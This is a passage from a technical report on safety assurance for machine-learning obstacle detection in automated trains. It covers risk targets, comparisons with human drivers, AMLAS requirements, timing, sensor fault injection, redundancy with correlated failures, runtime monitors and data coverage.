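|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 to SIL 3 | Dangerous failures of a function, from fewer than 10⁻⁵ per hour (SIL 1) to fewer than 10⁻⁷ (SIL 3) | Explicit risk estimation for selected automated driving functions |
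| 1% | Failures per demand | safe.trAIn's extension of that work |
| 10⁻³ per hour | Human errors | A simple assumption about drivers |
| About 30% | Collisions that drivers avoid in good visibility | Accident records |

Part of the conflict comes from the units. To convert a probability of failure on demand into an hourly rate, analysts need to know how often the demand occurs:

missed obstacles per hour = obstacles per hour × probability of failure on demand.

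With a 1% probability of failure, a train would have to meet fewer than one obstacle per 1,000 hours for the rate to fall below the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵, and fewer than one per 100,000 hours for it to fall below the SIL 3 limit.

The accident records behind the 30% figure give a rough idea of the real frequency. In *Analysing Railway Accidents*, Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024) used 921 accidents on one European regional network between January 2022 and January 2024. They assumed that each of the network's roughly 700 daily train journeys lasted 1.5 hours, which gives about 800,000 train hours and 1.2 accidents per 1,000 hours. Adding the collisions that drivers are estimated to have avoided gives about 1.3 obstacles per 1,000 hours. A detector that missed 1% of these obstacles, the target rate, would miss 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. This is slightly above the SIL 1 limit, so the target is fairly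 close to the lower end of the SIL range on this network. However, the records include wild animals and trees, and a target that counted only people would look different.

The human error rate of 10⁻³ is harder to interpret, because Tagiew and Balaji define human error probability as the error rate for a task, and a driver may watch the track for an hour without encountering an obstacle. If the figure means that a driver overlooks one obstacle in a thousand, a comparable detector would need a 0.1% probability of failure on demand, ten times stricter than safe.trAIn's target. Thomas and Conrad call the assumption simplistic and note that it would lead to comparatively high safety targets.

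### How often drivers can stop in time

A train driver who sees an obstacle may still be unable to stop before reaching it. Tagiew and Balaji summarise German field experiments in which drivers saw a person at a median distance of 240 metres by day, 400 metres if the person wore a safety jacket, and less than 60 metres at night. If a train brakes at a constant 1 m/s², its stopping distance, ignoring reaction time, is v²/2, or about 390 metres from 100 km/h and 990 metres from 160 km/h. Under these assumptions, a driver who sees someone at 240 metres can stop in time only if the train is travelling at about 79 km/h or less.

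Lahneche and colleagues estimated how often drivers succeed in practice. Railways record collisions but seldom record obstacles for which a train stopped in time, so the total number of obstacles is unknown. To get around this, they assumed that drivers can never stop in time at night or in a curve, and that obstacles are equally common in all conditions. The collision rate in poor visibility then equals the obstacle rate, and any lower rate in good visibility is due to the driver:

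share avoided = 1 − (collision rate in good visibility / collision rate in poor visibility).

Trains covered 41.55% of their distance on straight track by day, but only 33.72% of the 611 accidents with usable locations happened there. The ratio of the two rates is

(33.72 / 41.55) / (66.28 / 58.45) ≈ 0.716,

so drivers avoided about 28% of collisions in good visibility, with a range of 16% to 40%. Across all conditions, the estimate is about 12%.

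These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If drivers avoid 10% of collisions in poor visibility, the estimate for good visibility rises to 36% and the overall figure to about 21%. Lahneche and colleagues also used a radius of 10 kilometres to separate curves from straight track. On such a gentle curve, the track 500 metres ahead is only about 12 metres to the side, and a driver could often see it across open land. Accidents involving wild animals were among the most common. If animals cross the line more often at night, some of the difference is due to the animals rather than the drivers.

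The 28% therefore cannot serve as a precise target, but it shows that "as good as a driver" can mean very different things. A driver may notice nearly every person and still hit most of them because the train cannot stop. Similarly, a detector with a 1% miss rate does not necessarily prevent 99% of collisions. Before anyone compares drivers with detectors, the safety case has to define a demand, for example as a person visible on the track while the train can still stop.

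Late braking can still help. If the train in the example brakes from 100 km/h at 240 metres, it reaches the person at about 61 km/h and roughly two seconds later than at full speed, which may give them enough time to step aside. Lahneche and colleagues recommend long-range detection at least as good as a driver's, partly because a slower impact also reduces the risk of derailment. A metric that counts only avoided collisions would not measure the benefit of a slower impact.

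Better measurements of drivers would help, because recent ones show how quickly drivers react but not how often they fail to react. Tagiew and Balaji published 711 reactions from 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. The drivers travelled at 40, 100 or 160 km/h and sounded the horn when they saw a coloured cube on or near straight track. They knew that cubes would appear, and met them far more often than drivers meet real obstacles. Neither the project report nor the cleaned data gives the number of cubes the drivers missed. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (Tagiew, 2023) proposes a common measure for detection systems and drivers that could also help predict accidents in a given ODD.

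Current equipment may not meet even modest targets outside its intended setting. Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) describes static daytime trials in a shunting yard, where a system based mainly on stereo cameras detected people at about 50 to 70 metres. At the braking rate above, a train travelling at 36 km/h could stop within 50 metres. That detection range may be enough in a yard, but it is far shorter than the 240 metres at which drivers on an open line saw a person by day.

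German researchers have tried to set the acceptance criteria separately from the technology. In *Approach for a Risk Analysis for Automated Train Operation*, Braband describes a project for the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research in which they chose a semi-quantitative analysis. The project's contract excluded safety targets for technical components. Engineers would still have to turn any agreed criteria for the whole operation into requirements for the detector and its network.

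### From missed stop signs to image frames

The stop-sign example in AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring the safety of machine learning, shows this translation more completely than any published railway project. AMLAS has six stages: defining the scope of the safety argument, setting requirements for the model, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces part of the safety case, and engineers may have to return to an earlier stage if they find problems.

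In Stage 1 of AMLAS, engineers collect the system's safety requirements and describe the component, the system around it and the environment. They then assign requirements to the component without referring to any machine learning technique. The resulting argument assumes that the earlier hazard analysis identified the right requirements, so AMLAS cannot make up for a hazard that analysts missed at the application level.

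For a self-driving car, the application must not miss stop signs. Besides correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres, Paterson and colleagues set two more requirements for the object detector:

- The probability that it reports a stop sign where none exists must be below 1% in each frame.
- It must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

No figure is given for the acceptable number of missed signs, so testing the 95% requirement needs some invented numbers. Suppose that a car passes 50 stop signs per 1,000 miles and may miss one sign in 20,000 miles. That is one miss in 1,000 signs, or 0.1%. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with comfortable braking at 3 m/s², the car needs 37.5 metres to stop. From 80 metres away, it has 42.5 metres in which to recognise the sign. It covers that distance in 2.8 seconds, which gives 28 frames at ten frames a second.

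A detector that cannot recognise a faded sign in one frame will probably fail in the next, because successive frames show the same sign in almost the same light. The chance of missing the sign in all 28 frames is therefore probably much higher than 0.05²⁸, or about 4 × 10⁻³⁷, which assumes that each frame has an independent 5% chance of a miss. If engineers apply the 95% requirement to frames pooled over all signs, a detector that misses every frame of one sign in twenty still passes, and the car would miss 50 signs in 20,000 miles instead of one.

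Applying the 95% to each sign separately would prevent this. It would also be strict, since the detector could miss at most one of the 28 frames. The wording should also exclude frames that come too late to help the car stop. A car that waits ten seconds at a sign collects another 100 easy frames, which improve the percentage.

The limit on false detections has a similar weakness. At ten frames a second, 1% means 360 false reports an hour. If the errors were independent and the car reacted only to three in a row, it would brake wrongly about once every 28 hours. However, a red advertising board that looks like a stop sign could cause a false report in every frame. Whether the requirement is safe therefore depends on how the car combines frames and how long errors last, and the 1% figure includes neither.

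### One score for three requirements

In Stage 2, engineers translate the component's requirements into requirements for the model. Under AMLAS, these must include at least one requirement on performance and one on robustness. In the example, Paterson and colleagues use mean average precision for both.

A detector draws a box around each object it reports and gives it a confidence score. Accepting reports with lower confidence raises recall (the share of real signs found) and usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises the whole range:

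AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr,

where p(r) is the precision at recall r. Mean average precision is the average over types of object, so for stop signs alone the two are the same. A report counts as correct if its box overlaps the labelled box sufficiently. Developers measure this by dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover, and often require at least 0.5.

The model must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A model can do this and still fail a component requirement, although Paterson and colleagues say that the measure combines all three. For example, a detector that finds 90% of signs, never finds the rest and makes no false reports has an average precision of 0.90, but it fails the 95% requirement. A detector that finds every sign also scores 0.90 if one in ten of its reports is false at every confidence threshold. In 9,000 frames with one sign each, it would make 1,000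 false reports, or about 11 per 100 frames, when the requirement is fewer than one.

A detector can also meet the limits but score too low. In a test set of 10,000 frames with 100 signs, a detector that found every sign and made false reports in just under 1% of frames would produce almost as many false reports as correct ones. Its average precision could be far below 0.90. Unlike the component requirement, the score depends on how common signs are in the test set.

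The overlap is also a poor measure of a sign's position because it compares areas in an image, not distances on the road. Suppose a predicted box has the right centre but is 20% too small in width and height. The overlap is 0.64, so the report counts as correct. If the car estimates distance from the size of the box, it will place a sign that is 80 metres away at about 100 metres. Limiting the error to 1.2 metres at that range would require a box size accurate to about 1.5%, which is less than a third of a pixel for a sign 20 pixels wide. Another sensor could measure the distance more accurately, but the position requirement would then no longer apply to the image model alone.

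Paterson and colleagues propose to calculate distances from the development images and show that a box which fails the overlap test also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. The safety argument needs the reverse, that every box which breaks the distance limit also fails the overlap test. Otherwise, a model could pass the test with boxes that put signs in the wrong place.

Under the robustness requirement, the model must keep its score of 0.90 across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. These make 1,728 combinations. If the team changes only one condition at a time, it needs 16 tests, including the normal case, but will never test a damaged sign in fog at night. If the team averages the scores over all images, a model could reach 0.90 by scoring 0.92 on 95% of them and 0.52 on the remaining 5%. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024)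 warn in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* that averages can conceal rare situations that a system consistently handles badly.

Paterson and colleagues note that a single threshold is rarely enough to define safe performance and that engineers have to consider several metrics. Their example would be stronger if it followed this advice and set separate limits for missed signs, false reports and position errors, applying each limit to every important condition at the confidence threshold the car will use.

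### Checking the translation before training

A model can meet its requirements and still be unsafe if the system's safety needs were wrongly translated into those requirements. Under AMLAS, engineers therefore validate the model's requirements against those of the component and the system. Paterson and colleagues describe two common ways of doing this, one of which is for experts to review whether the model's requirements would deliver the intended safety. A reviewer who understands both braking and average precision might notice the pooled percentages or the missing link between box size and distance, but specialists who each know only one of these subjects could easily overlook them.

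Engineers can also test the model requirements in simulation without a trained network. They can use a program that deliberately makes as many errors as the requirements allow, and vary the pattern of errors by spreading them randomly over frames, concentrating them on a few signs, or limiting them to fog. If the simulated car drives past too many signs, the requirements are too weak. If it stops safely in all these cases, engineers have better grounds for the thresholds, provided that the simulated braking, frame rate and decision rules match the real car's.

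Engineers could test the regional train's 1% target in the same way, by assuming that all the permitted misses fall in one group, such as track workers crouching at dusk. If one demand in a hundred involves such a worker, the train could miss every one of them and still meet the target. The railway would then need a separate limit for that group before the model team starts collecting images.

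## Architecture analysis and integration tests of the component

A limit on how many track workers may be missed applies to the assembled detection unit, and the trained network is only one part of that unit. Component engineers have to show that the sensors deliver usable data, that the computer processes the data in time, and that the other parts of the unit catch enough of the network's errors.

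### What surrounds the model

*Integrating Object Detection, LiDAR-Enhanced Depth Estimation, and Segmentation Models for Railway Environments* (Giannico, Nesti and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit of this kind. A camera feeds three neural networks, which outline the track, detect objects and estimate the distance of every pixel. Lidar measurements correct the distances, and conventional software flags objects that overlap a widened strip around the track. A tracker follows each object from frame to frame and smooths its estimated distance. In synthetic scenes, the average distance error was as low as 0.63 metres.

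Some of the unit's behaviour comes from the software around the networks. When an obstacle stands on the rails, the track network may return a broken outline, probably because its training images contained few such scenes. The software then reuses the last valid outline. This should work on straight track, where successive frames look alike. At a junction, however, the old outline could follow the track the train has just left, an error that testing each network separately would not reveal.

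The surrounding software also determines which model errors matter. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stationary vehicle. The car's tracker drops an object after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames, and five more misses lead to a crash. A detector that misses only a tenth of all frames could therefore cause a crash if those misses were consecutive, whereas missing every second frame would never cause the tracker to drop the vehicle.

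### Timing on the target computer

Developers often measure a model's speed on a workstation, but a smaller on-board computer may well be slower. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) added 0.5 milliseconds of processing per frame to a detector that combines camera and lidar data, an increase of 0.4%. The detector therefore needed roughly 125 milliseconds per frame on a workstation graphics card, during which a train at 100 km/h travels 3.5 metres.

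The network accounts for only part of the delay. In an invented example, the camera takes 50 milliseconds to record and transmit an image, the network takes 80, the fusion stage 70 and the obstacle handler 50. If the unit waits for four more frames to confirm a detection, this adds 400 milliseconds at ten frames a second. The total delay is 650 milliseconds, during which a vehicle at 100 km/h travels 18 metres.

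That is small compared with a stopping distance of 390 metres, but delays can build up. Suppose the camera delivers a frame every 100 milliseconds and the computer takes 150 milliseconds to process each one. If the software processes every frame in order, after ten seconds it is about 3.3 seconds behind, and the train has travelled about 93 metres since the camera took the image being processed. Discarding old frames would prevent the backlog, so engineers have to test that the software does this.

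In a hardware-in-the-loop run, test equipment plays recorded or simulated sensor signals into the actual on-board computer through its normal connections, and engineers measure the time from the first image of a person to the brake request. The slowest response matters more than the average. The runs should include crowded platforms, because more objects can mean more processing, and a hot equipment cabinet, because many processors slow down as they heat up. Engineers should also compare the computer's detections with the model team's results on the same images, in case compressing the network has changed the detections.

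### Injecting sensor faults

Integration tests also have to cover sensors that are dirty, misaligned or broken. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) classify sensor faults by origin as hardware, environment, calibration, software or a combination of these. Their public toolkit alters recorded data in 94 ways (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar), each at four levels of severity. It also labels every altered frame with the fault, so engineers can check whether a monitor raised a warning.

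For the regional train, a tester might take a recording of a person on the track, add a fault for a few seconds and run the whole unit on it. If the unit misses the person but reports the fault, the train can still brake. A miss without a warning is the dangerous result, so testers should count it separately.

A crashed interface can stop sending data without any error message. If the software keeps using the last image, and that image shows a clear track, it will keep reporting a clear track however far the train travels. Checking the time stamp on each image is a simple safeguard. Late data are harder to spot. If the lidar runs one second behind, a person walking at 1.5 m/s may already be between the rails while the unit still places them beside the track.

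Misalignment is a particular problem at railway distances. If vibration turns a camera by half a degree, an object 200 metres away appears to shift sideways by about 1.7 metres, more than the 1.435 metres between the rails of a standard track. Even if the network detects a person perfectly, the unit could still assign them to the wrong place. Possenti and colleagues warn that gradual drift is especially insidious because the system keeps running while its sensor readings diverge.

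Testing each fault at each severity takes 376 runs per recording. Testing every pair of faults this way would take almost 70,000, so engineers have to select plausible combinations, such as a misaligned sensor in fog. The toolkit alters recorded data to imitate the symptoms of faults. The published examples show altered images and scans, but not how much worse a detector performs on them. Engineers still need to unplug real cables and put dirt on real lenses to find out whether the equipment reports these faults.

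### Combining channels

Even with perfect sensors and a fast computer, a single learned model seldom reaches the integrity that a safety-critical function requires. Running a second copy on another computer protects against a failed chip, but both copies will make the same errors, such as missing a crouching worker. Designers therefore combine the model with something that works differently. Thomas and Conrad list conventional checkers, dissimilar networks, monitors for unfamiliar inputs, and comparisons with maps, satellite positioning and wheel-based distance measurement. ISO/PAS 8800 gives general guidance on such architectures, but designers have to adapt it to each application.

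In *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska propose pairing a neural network with conventional image processing in two channels, each with its own sensor. A simple voter resolves disagreements conservatively. If the channels report different distances to an obstacle, the voter passes on the shorter one. If they disagree for long about whether there is an obstacle, it reports a failure and the train makes an emergency stop.

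The benefit depends on how often both channels fail together. Suppose that each misses 10% of people on the track and that the train brakes if either reports someone. If the misses are independent, the pair misses

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%,

which just meets safe.trAIn's target. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses have a shared cause, such as low sun. The shared cause then defeats both channels on 1% of demands, and each has another 9% of misses of its own:

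0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09² = 0.01 + 0.0081 ≈ 1.8%.

The pair now fails the target by a wide margin. To meet it with the same proportion of shared misses, each channel could miss at most about 6.5% of people.

The voting rule also affects how often the system misses people and brakes wrongly. Suppose a third independent channel joins the first two, and each channel also raises a false alarm in 1% of clear scenes. If any single report triggers the brakes, the system misses 0.1% of people but brakes wrongly in about 3% of clear scenes. If two of the three channels have to agree, false alarms fall to 0.03%, but misses rise to 2.8%. Majority voting would therefore fail to meet the 1% target even if the channels were completely independent.

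### How often channels fail together

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured shared errors with a correlation coefficient ρ, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 when two equally reliable channels always fail together. If each channel fails with probability p, both fail with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

The example with shared causes corresponds to a correlation of 0.09. Gottschalk and colleagues found much higher values when they trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters or small photographs. With the same training data, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.74. Giving the networks separate data reduced it to between 0.57 and 0.66, while changing their architecture or starting weights made almost no difference. Networks given views of three-dimensional digits from different angles had a correlation of about 0.25.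 At that correlation, two channels that each miss 10% of cases would both miss the same case a little over 3% of the time.

Cao and colleagues provide evidence from a case closer to the train's. They ran separate camera and lidar detectors on the same street scenes and recorded which detectors found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The table compares the observed rate of joint failures with the rate expected if failures were independent. The observed rate for the letters is derived from the measured correlation.

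| Channels | Failures of each | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two letter-reading networks with separate training data | 10.4% | 1.1% | 6.5% |
| Camera and lidar, all distances | 53.6% and 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |
| Camera and lidar, within 10 metres | 18.7% and 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |

Cao and colleagues counted misses in single frames, included partly hidden objects, and treated a badly positioned detection as a miss, so these high miss rates don't mean that a car would overlook a third of the objects around it. Distance explains some of the shared failures, since both detectors do worse on faraway objects. But in every distance band, both detectors missed the same object more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

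Adding the camera to the lidar still helped, but by less than if the two sensors had failed independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring software voting by the share of the gain expected under independence that it actually delivers. Applied to the two sensors, this measure gives about 47% over all distances and 82% within 10 metres.

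Shared failures are an old problem in conventional software. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a classic experiment in which 27 programmers from two universities wrote the same program without communicating. Their versions failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) concludes from such work that diversity can bring significant gains, but usually much smaller ones than if failures were independent. Buying from different suppliers may not help much. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that pairs of language models from different families agreed on a wrong verdict in 8.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% or 8.4% for pairs within the same family, depending on how the verdicts were extracted.

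Developers can train networks to make different errors, but this lowers their accuracy. Gottschalk and colleagues got the correlation between two letter-reading networks below 0.3 only by letting their average accuracy fall from over 91% to roughly 72%. Using different sensors seems better, provided that they have different weaknesses. Three cameras behind the same windscreen, for example, can all be obscured by the same dirt. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) accordingly recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers instead of the number of sensors.

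### When the target is much stricter

Engineers can test the assembled pair against a 1% target without assuming that its two parts fail independently. About 300 independent demands without a miss would support the claim at 95% confidence. Engineers are more tempted to multiply failure rates when the target is too strict to test.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* gives an example for slow freight trains. Each module pairs a neural network with conventional image processing. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles independently, the module misses 0.04² = 0.16%. The train carries three modules and brakes unless all three report a clear track. With two demands a day, the rate of dangerous misses is

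(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

far below the target of 10⁻⁷.

This result depends on the channels sharing almost no failures. To meet the target, all six channels can fail together on at most 1.2 in a million demands. Since each channel misses 4% of obstacles, at most about one in 33,000 of its misses can be shared by all six. In the letter-reading experiment, one network shared more than half of its errors with the other. A single train would need over 1,000 years to encounter enough obstacles to check this directly. Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving a sufficiently low correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system.

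The freight design separates the channels' cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, which is good protection against hardware faults. For the software, it relies on weaker evidence, a statistical test of whether the two channels base their decisions on the same pixels. The channels could use different parts of an image and still both miss a grey coat against grey ballast. Failing to find a dependence also does not prove there is none, especially at one in 33,000.

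Under the railway standard EN 50129, redundancy counts only as protection against random hardware faults. The freight design would therefore need another basis for certification, and its developers suggest ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products.

### Monitors and fallback

A monitor can help by recognising conditions in which the channels are likely to fail. One kind checks for out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the data the developers used. In *Safe.trAIn: AI as train conductor on regional railways*, the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS describes PROWL, a method its researchers developed to detect objects outside the ODD without labelled examples of them. It could flag a shopping trolley on the line even if nobody had collected pictures of trolleys. However, this kind of monitor does not check whether the network's output is correct. The network may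 handle the trolley correctly but miss a worker in an ordinary scene, and the monitor would not flag that error.

Networks can also learn to give less weight to a poor sensor. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) reports that one such method responded only weakly to some faults, such as a shift in colours, and that it could no longer identify where the remaining data were reliable when a sensor's signal disappeared completely. The paper proposes adding a separate signal of sensor health or a fallback.

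Maps provide another check. If the map shows a left-hand curve and the network outlines a track to the right, the unit should reject the outline. A map cannot show whether a person is on the track, but it can help measure the detector's current range. If the unit usually recognises a certain signal mast at 300 metres but today recognises it only at 120, the train should slow down.

Once a monitor raises a warning, the unit needs a fallback. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a road vehicle that runs several different AI models at once and combines the outputs that pass its checks. A detector that uses no learning serves as a backup to these models. It clusters sensor measurements and fits simple shapes to them, using rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. Engineers can analyse these rules with conventional methods, but a cylinder would probably be a poor fit for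 a person lying across the rails.

### Can a checker provide all the safety?

Some engineers would go further and make safety depend entirely on the conventional part. In CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), a network proposes that the track ahead is clear, and an independent controller tests the proposal against rules on the track's geometry, gauge, parallel rails and curvature. Because safety depends solely on the controller, nobody has to justify the network's inner workings. CLEARSY, a French safety engineering company, built a proof of concept for the International Union of Railways. It describes the approach as reliable, but its short announcement gives no error rates.

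The argument is sound if the checker meets the target alone. The dangerous case is a wrong "clear" proposal that the checker accepts:

P(danger) = P(wrong proposal) × P(checker accepts it, given that it is wrong).

Without safety evidence for the network, engineers have to assume that it is always wrong when a person is on the track. To meet a 1% target, the checker can then accept at most 1% of its wrong proposals. If the checker accepts 20% of them, meeting the target requires proof that the network is wrong no more than 5% of the time in this situation.

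Some tasks suit this arrangement very well. For example, an AI energy optimiser might propose a train speed every second. Finding the most economical speed is difficult, but to confirm that a speed is safe, a checker only has to compare it with the speed limit and the distance in which the train must be able to stop. Engineers can build this checker with existing railway methods.

Obstacle detection is less suitable, because the proposal to be checked is that something is absent. Geometry rules can reject an outline that could not be a railway track, but they cannot detect a child sitting between the rails, because the child does not change the gauge. To confirm that the space is empty, the checker needs its own evidence, such as lidar reflections from the track bed up to the stopping distance. The checker then becomes a second obstacle detector, with the same range and weather problems that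 led designers to use a network.

A strict checker also stops trains when the track is clear. If it examines the track once a second and wrongly rejects 0.1% of clear views, it will stop the train 3.6 times an hour. Waiting for three rejections in a row would remove nearly all of these stops if the errors were independent. However, a wet track bed could cause a rejection every second, and a train at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in each second of waiting. In the design by Haxthausen and colleagues, a train that loses a vital function switches to remote or manual control and can return to autonomous operation only after a manual reset. On a single-track line, a checker that keeps rejecting clear views could therefore delay every train behind.

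Haxthausen and colleagues are more cautious than CLEARSY. They want the conventional channel so that the network is never a single point of failure, but they still require evidence that the network is free of systematic errors. Their rule seems better for obstacle detection on an open line.

### Reusing the evidence

A supplier that has completed all these tests will want to sell the same unit for other trains. The table lists the assumptions that must accompany the evidence.

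| Assumption | Example | If it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Haxthausen and colleagues found evidence of reliable obstacle detection only up to 120 km/h | Repeat range and timing tests |
| Frequency of obstacles | Two demands a day in the freight example | Recalculate the hourly rate, which rises in proportion |
| Sensor position and lens | Camera height and viewing angle | Repeat calibration and detection tests |
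| Computer and software | Network version, processor and image scaling | Repeat timing runs and compare outputs |
| Safe fallback | The train can stop anywhere on the line | Repeat the hazard analysis, for instance for long tunnels |

Speed is easy to underestimate. Giannico and colleagues point out that a fast train's braking distance often exceeds the range of its sensors.

Cao and colleagues trained a program to predict whether the camera, the lidar, both or neither would find an object, then tested it on two data sets from vehicles with different sensors. It reached 90% to 91% of the score of a program retrained on the new data, so the pattern carried over fairly well. The detection rates did vary between data sets. The camera alone found 13.7% of pedestrians in the original data, and 11.2% and 14.8% in the other two sets. Even on one vehicle, lidar had a larger advantage behind the car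 than in front, probably because the rear camera had a wider lens.

A new operator can use such patterns to decide what to test first, for example small objects at middle distances, but should measure the miss rates again. If the unit moves to a railcar with a lower camera position, the results for the voter and the power supplies can stay in the file. Detection has to be tested again on recordings from that position, and if the network performs worse, the supplier will have to retrain it.

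## Data checks and statistical tests of the model

Retraining takes developers back through data collection, learning and verification, and Ladj and Boussif want them to check particular properties at each stage. These are quality, completeness and balance for the data; accuracy, robustness, reusability and interpretability for learning; and coverage, representativeness and comprehensiveness for verification. Ladj and Boussif recommend the survey by Ashmore and colleagues as an initial framework, but that survey has a different list for verification, where results should be comprehensive, relevant to the system's context and comprehensible to the people who use them. Comprehensibility belongs on a railway's list because safety staff who are not machine learning specialists will have to judge the test report.

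### Four requirements on the data

In AMLAS, the York method for machine learning safety cases, engineers write requirements for the data under four headings before they generate the data sets. Relevance is how well the data match the operating environment and the equipment. Completeness is whether the data cover the conditions in the ODD and the important combinations of those conditions. Accuracy concerns errors in measurement and labelling, and balance concerns the number of examples in each class. Ladj and Boussif presumably include relevance and accuracy under "quality".

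Paterson and colleagues apply the four headings to their road-sign detector. The images should resemble those from the car's own camera and show signs found on UK roads. The example team's images come from a different camera with the same resolution. They were taken in Germany, so the team has to remove signs that do not apply in Britain. Labellers must draw each box around the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it. The team trains them to do this and checks a random sample of their work. Each sign in the Highway Code should appear equally often. Warnings about particular wild animals are too rare, so the team merges them into one class. It also discards surplus speed-limit signs. The data should also contain every viable combination of rain, fog, glare and the other listed conditions. Images of heavy rain are scarce, so the team adds synthetic ones.

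Some of these repairs need their own evidence. A detector trained on the merged class cannot tell a deer warning from one about wild horses, which is harmless only if the car responds to both the same way. Two cameras with the same resolution can differ in colour, sharpness and exposure, so the team could photograph the same signs with both and compare the detector's miss rates. Synthetic rain is harder to justify. Ashmore and colleagues say it is an open problem to show that synthetic samples reflect the real environment and not the quirks of a simulator.

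A second labeller can relabel a sample of images to measure labelling accuracy. The most important errors are people the first labellers left out. If labellers overlook 1% of the people in the verification images, the test cannot detect whether the model misses those people. They are probably hard to see, so the model may well miss them too. If the detector is allowed to miss at most 1% of people, labelling errors of that size could hide a failure to meet the target.

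Balance and completeness can conflict. Ashmore and colleagues describe balance as an internal property of the data set, which developers can check by counting, and completeness as an external property that depends on the world. On a real railway line, a person might appear on the track in one image in 100,000. Developers need a far higher share for training, so a well-balanced training set will not reflect how often people appear in normal operation.

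To check whether a dataset is complete, Ashmore and colleagues divide the range of possible inputs into several parts. These include inputs expected in normal operation, such as those affected by a fly on the lens, inputs resulting from faults elsewhere in the system, such as a cracked lens, and inputs from an attacker. The team can collect data with flies on the lens by running trains in summer, but will usually have to simulate cracks. Developers can also look for large regions of the input range that contain no data. If the train later encounters an input from the middle of such a region, the system should detect that the model has no training data for it.

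### Dividing the operating domain into cells

Engineers who apply Thomas and Conrad's division of the ODD into small domains, or cells, have to sort their data by cell and count what they have in each. An engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) described a similar practice, in which engineers sort camera images by the ODD's descriptions to find out which data are missing, then collect more. Another interviewee warned that some data, such as images with animals, are hard to obtain even when everyone knows they are needed.

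The invented figures below show why the team has to count both training and verification data in each cell.

| Cell | Training scenes | Verification demands | Misses | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, daylight | 4,000 | 600 | 1 | None |
| Crouching, dusk | 12 | 80 | 9 | Collect training scenes and retrain |
| Lying down, night | 300 | 4 | 0 | Collect verification demands |
| Crouching, snow | 0 | 0 | – | Collect both, or exclude snow from the ODD |

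The third row shows no misses, but it includes only four people. A detector that missed half of all people lying on the track at night would still find all four about once in sixteen attempts. Across the whole table, the detector missed 10 of 684 people (1.5%), and 9 of those misses came from one cell.

Engineers also have to decide where one cell ends and the next begins. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), the boundaries of a system's ODD do not always match the boundaries that matter in the data. An operator counts "light rain" as a single condition, but drops on the lens and a shiny wet track bed may change the network's input image in two quite different ways. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) therefore refines the operating domain down through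 the layers of a design, so that each layer has its own ODD. For the train, "dusk" in the application might become a range of light levels for the camera and a range of contrasts for the network.

### Filled cells in the wrong proportions

A data set can have examples in every cell and still be unrepresentative. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, measure this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

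D = Σ P(i) ln [P(i) / Q(i)],

where P(i) is the expected share of cell i in operation and Q(i) is its share in the data. D is zero if the two match. Suppose a railway expects 60% of encounters by day, 10% at dusk and 30% at night, but its data contain 90%, 8% and 2%. All three cells are filled, yet D is about 0.59. Stefani and colleagues suggest treating values below 0.15 as good and values of 0.5 or more as a failure. These are engineering guidelines and not regulatory limits.

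Stefani and colleagues prefer to base the expected shares on real operating data, followed by reference simulations, a physically reasonable assumption and, last, expert knowledge. They want developers to document the choice. They tried the method on 1.97 million rows of simulated data for two aircraft collision-avoidance systems. For the relative altitude of the two aircraft, the data filled about 90% of the 100 bins but clustered around zero, and the divergence was 1.04. For the bearing to the other aircraft, the data filled 99% of the bins, but the divergence was still 1.12. The researchers had not collected these data to be representative and set the expected distributions by judgement, so the result illustrates the method and does not reveal a fault in either system.

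EASA names the chi-squared test as one way to make this comparison. It proved useless here, because with so many rows it rejected even data that were almost perfectly uniform. Stefani and colleagues therefore added Cramér's V, which they define as

V = √(χ² / n),

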